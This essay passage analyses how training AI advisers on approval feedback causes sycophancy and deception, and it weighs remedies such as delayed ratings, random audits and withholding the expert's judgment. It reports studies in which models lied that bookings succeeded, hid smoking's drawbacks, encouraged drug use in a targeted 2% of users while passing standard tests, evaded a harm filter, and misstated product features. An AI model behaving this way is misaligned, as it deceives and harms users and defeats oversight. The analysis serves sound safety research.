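A system can also gain approval by changing the person. Suppose a doctor accepts 60% of recommendations for a drug, and the system could raise that to 90% by first making ten pushy recommendations that the doctor will reject. Over the next 100 patients, it would gain 30 more acceptances, which outweighs the ten rejections. A reward for acceptance doesn't distinguish this from teaching the doctor something true.

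In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking for the first time. Those who did it tended to enjoy it and then gave better ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more users went ahead.

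The dishonesty was plainer in other settings. When a booking tool failed, users who heard about the error gave bad ratings, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in people who wanted that encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and included hints about each user's character in the conversation. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to that 2% and behaved properly with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests did not change. This kind of targeting is possible only when a system personalises its responses. In a hospital, the equivalent would be a system that challenged careful doctors too rarely and recommended anything at all to those who accept everything.

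The simulated ratings clearly caused the change in behaviour, because the same model behaved well before training, but real people might not give such ratings. Williams and colleagues call the smoking setting unrealistic but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to cause the change. They also tried training over longer conversations, where changing the user's mind should earn more reward, but the training became unstable. Of the four distortions, this one has the least evidence from real users.

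### Can real users catch the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live users gives a model more chances to cheat, but they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, while real users have work to finish and will notice. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each trick reveals a problem to fix.

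The reply is right that users notice some tricks. Broken tool calls leave them with nothing, and users of GPT-4o helped reveal within days a problem that weeks of testing had missed. But Cursor found the excess clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and in Wen and colleagues' study, programmers who could run the code still approved nearly half of the faulty programs. A trick that affects only 2% of users will also hardly change the average rating. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want and, in expert work, on what the expert wants being right.

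Filters do not reliably keep harmful advice out of the training data. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the weather at their destination. This was harder for the filter to detect.

### Waiting for a later signal

If people approve recommendations too quickly, a system could wait and judge them by later evidence. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor similarly measures whether edits stay in the code.

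In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much delaying feedback helps. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant. Simulated customers rated one right after the conversation and the other after learning whether the product met their needs. The assistants then advised 200 real people shopping for items with hidden features in an imaginary store.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
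|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing had a value of 0, so people would have been better off ignoring the first assistant. It claimed, for example, that televisions had a resolution they lacked. The two versions received almost equal immediate ratings, so a company that looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one.

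The two assistants differed only in when the customer gave the rating, so the experiment isolates the effect of timing well. But a later rating helps only if the fault has appeared by then. These shoppers learned at once whether the television met their needs, whereas a security hole or an excessive dose can go unnoticed for much longer.

The participants were also ordinary shoppers making simulated purchases. Neither this experiment nor those by Wen, Williams, Han and their colleagues trained an adviser on individual experts' approvals and then measured the results of the experts' real work. A hospital could test this by randomly giving some doctors an adviser trained on their own acceptances and others one trained on outcomes, then comparing how their patients fare.

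### Checking a random sample

Establishing the outcome of every case is often too expensive, but a hospital could have reviewers check a random fraction $f$ of cases. Suppose the system earns 1 for every acceptance, plus $K$ for each correct decision the reviewers find. When the expert in the opening example is wrong, the system earns $0.4+0.4fK$ on average by telling the truth and 1 by echoing the expert. Telling the truth earns more if $fK$ is above 1.5. If reviewers check 5% of cases, a correct decision has to be worth more than 30 acceptances.

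A smaller reward is enough if correct advice earns it whether or not the expert accepts the advice. Telling the truth then earns $0.4+fK$, so $K$ needs to be only 12. For an expert who accepts 10% of contradictions, $K$ must be 180 if the reward depends on acceptance and 18 if it doesn't. But this also rewards correct advice that the expert will almost certainly reject, which wastes the expert's time. Large, rare rewards also make training noisy. A doctor with 48 relevant patients a year would have two or three cases checked, so the system would have to pool checks from many doctors.

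The sample of advice to review has to be random. If reviewers check only the advice that looks odd, they will miss errors in advice that repeats what the user already believes, because it never looks odd. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) proves a version of this for a company that wants its model to look as reliable on every topic as it is on the advertised ones. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company's best policy is to move some answers towards what the user already believes, even if nobody rewards agreement.

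In Cheng and Reshidi's model, checking all answers equally often has a different flaw. A well-informed source can justify answers far from the user's prior belief, so such answers look reliable, and a company with a weaker model gains by exaggerating. Suppose the advertised model would put 80% of the weight on its own evidence and 20% on the user's prior belief, but the actual model can justify only 50% on its evidence. By their formula, the company's best policy exaggerates each departure from the user's belief by 26% if nobody checks, by 22% if users check a tenth of answers, and by 9% if they check everything. The company exaggerates to look reliable, so a hospital can remove the incentive by training its system on the accuracy reviewers find instead of its reputation with doctors.

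### Getting the expert's judgment first

The boss in Prendergast's model would get more honest work by hiding their own estimate until the employee had reported. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses usually reveal their estimate first, perhaps because their own superiors judge them by whether their staff agree with them. Clinicians who give a chatbot their suspected diagnosis along with the case make the same mistake, but they do it because they are trying to be helpful.

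A system can record the expert's judgment and keep it from the model that gives the advice. The recorded judgment shows which acceptances changed a decision and which only confirmed one. In the opening example, it would show that the echo's 100 acceptances had changed no decisions. Lopez and colleagues similarly recommend getting the model's view before the clinician's when a model tends to conform.

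Hiding the expert's judgment from the model has drawbacks. The expert has to commit to an answer in every case, which takes time, and the model doesn't receive what the expert has noticed at the bedside. A doctor could still share observations without conclusions, for example by entering the potassium reading but not the diagnosis. A personal model can often predict the expert's judgment anyway, so hiding it works best with a reward that doesn't favour agreement.

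A warning helps when the model has to see the clinician's reasoning. Lopez and colleagues put a sentence before the clinician's notes saying that the clinician was not confident in them. Misleading notes had cut GPT-5's inclusion of the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the warning closed that gap without losing the benefit of good notes. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous next steps. For those, it worked better to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all the models, this filter reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps.

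### Personalising the presentation

One proposal is to use accept/reject feedback only to decide how advice is presented. A model trained on outcomes would choose the treatment, and the doctor's past responses would determine how long the explanation is, how the facts are ordered and when they appear. An expert's preference could also settle ties between equally good options. The balanced advice given to air traffic controllers goes further than settling ties, because it gives up some efficiency to match the controller's style. Controllers liked it almost as much as advice in their own style.

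Presentation can't be cleanly separated from substance. Meta's training on hearts mainly changed the chatbot's tone, yet the helpfulness score still fell. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the argument that misled people was itself a kind of presentation. Suppose better wording raises the share of contradictions the expert accepts from 40% to 80%. With a perfectly truthful adviser, correct decisions rise from 85 to 95 out of 100. If the adviser is right in only 40% of its contradictions, the same wording leads to fewer correct decisions.

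A safer version would not let feedback change the content relevant to the decision, including the main risks, the alternatives and the system's confidence. Feedback would adjust only the rest. Designers could test each style on practice cases with known answers. If a style leads experts to accept more of the good advice but not more of the bad, it has helped them judge. If they accept more of both, the style is only more persuasive.
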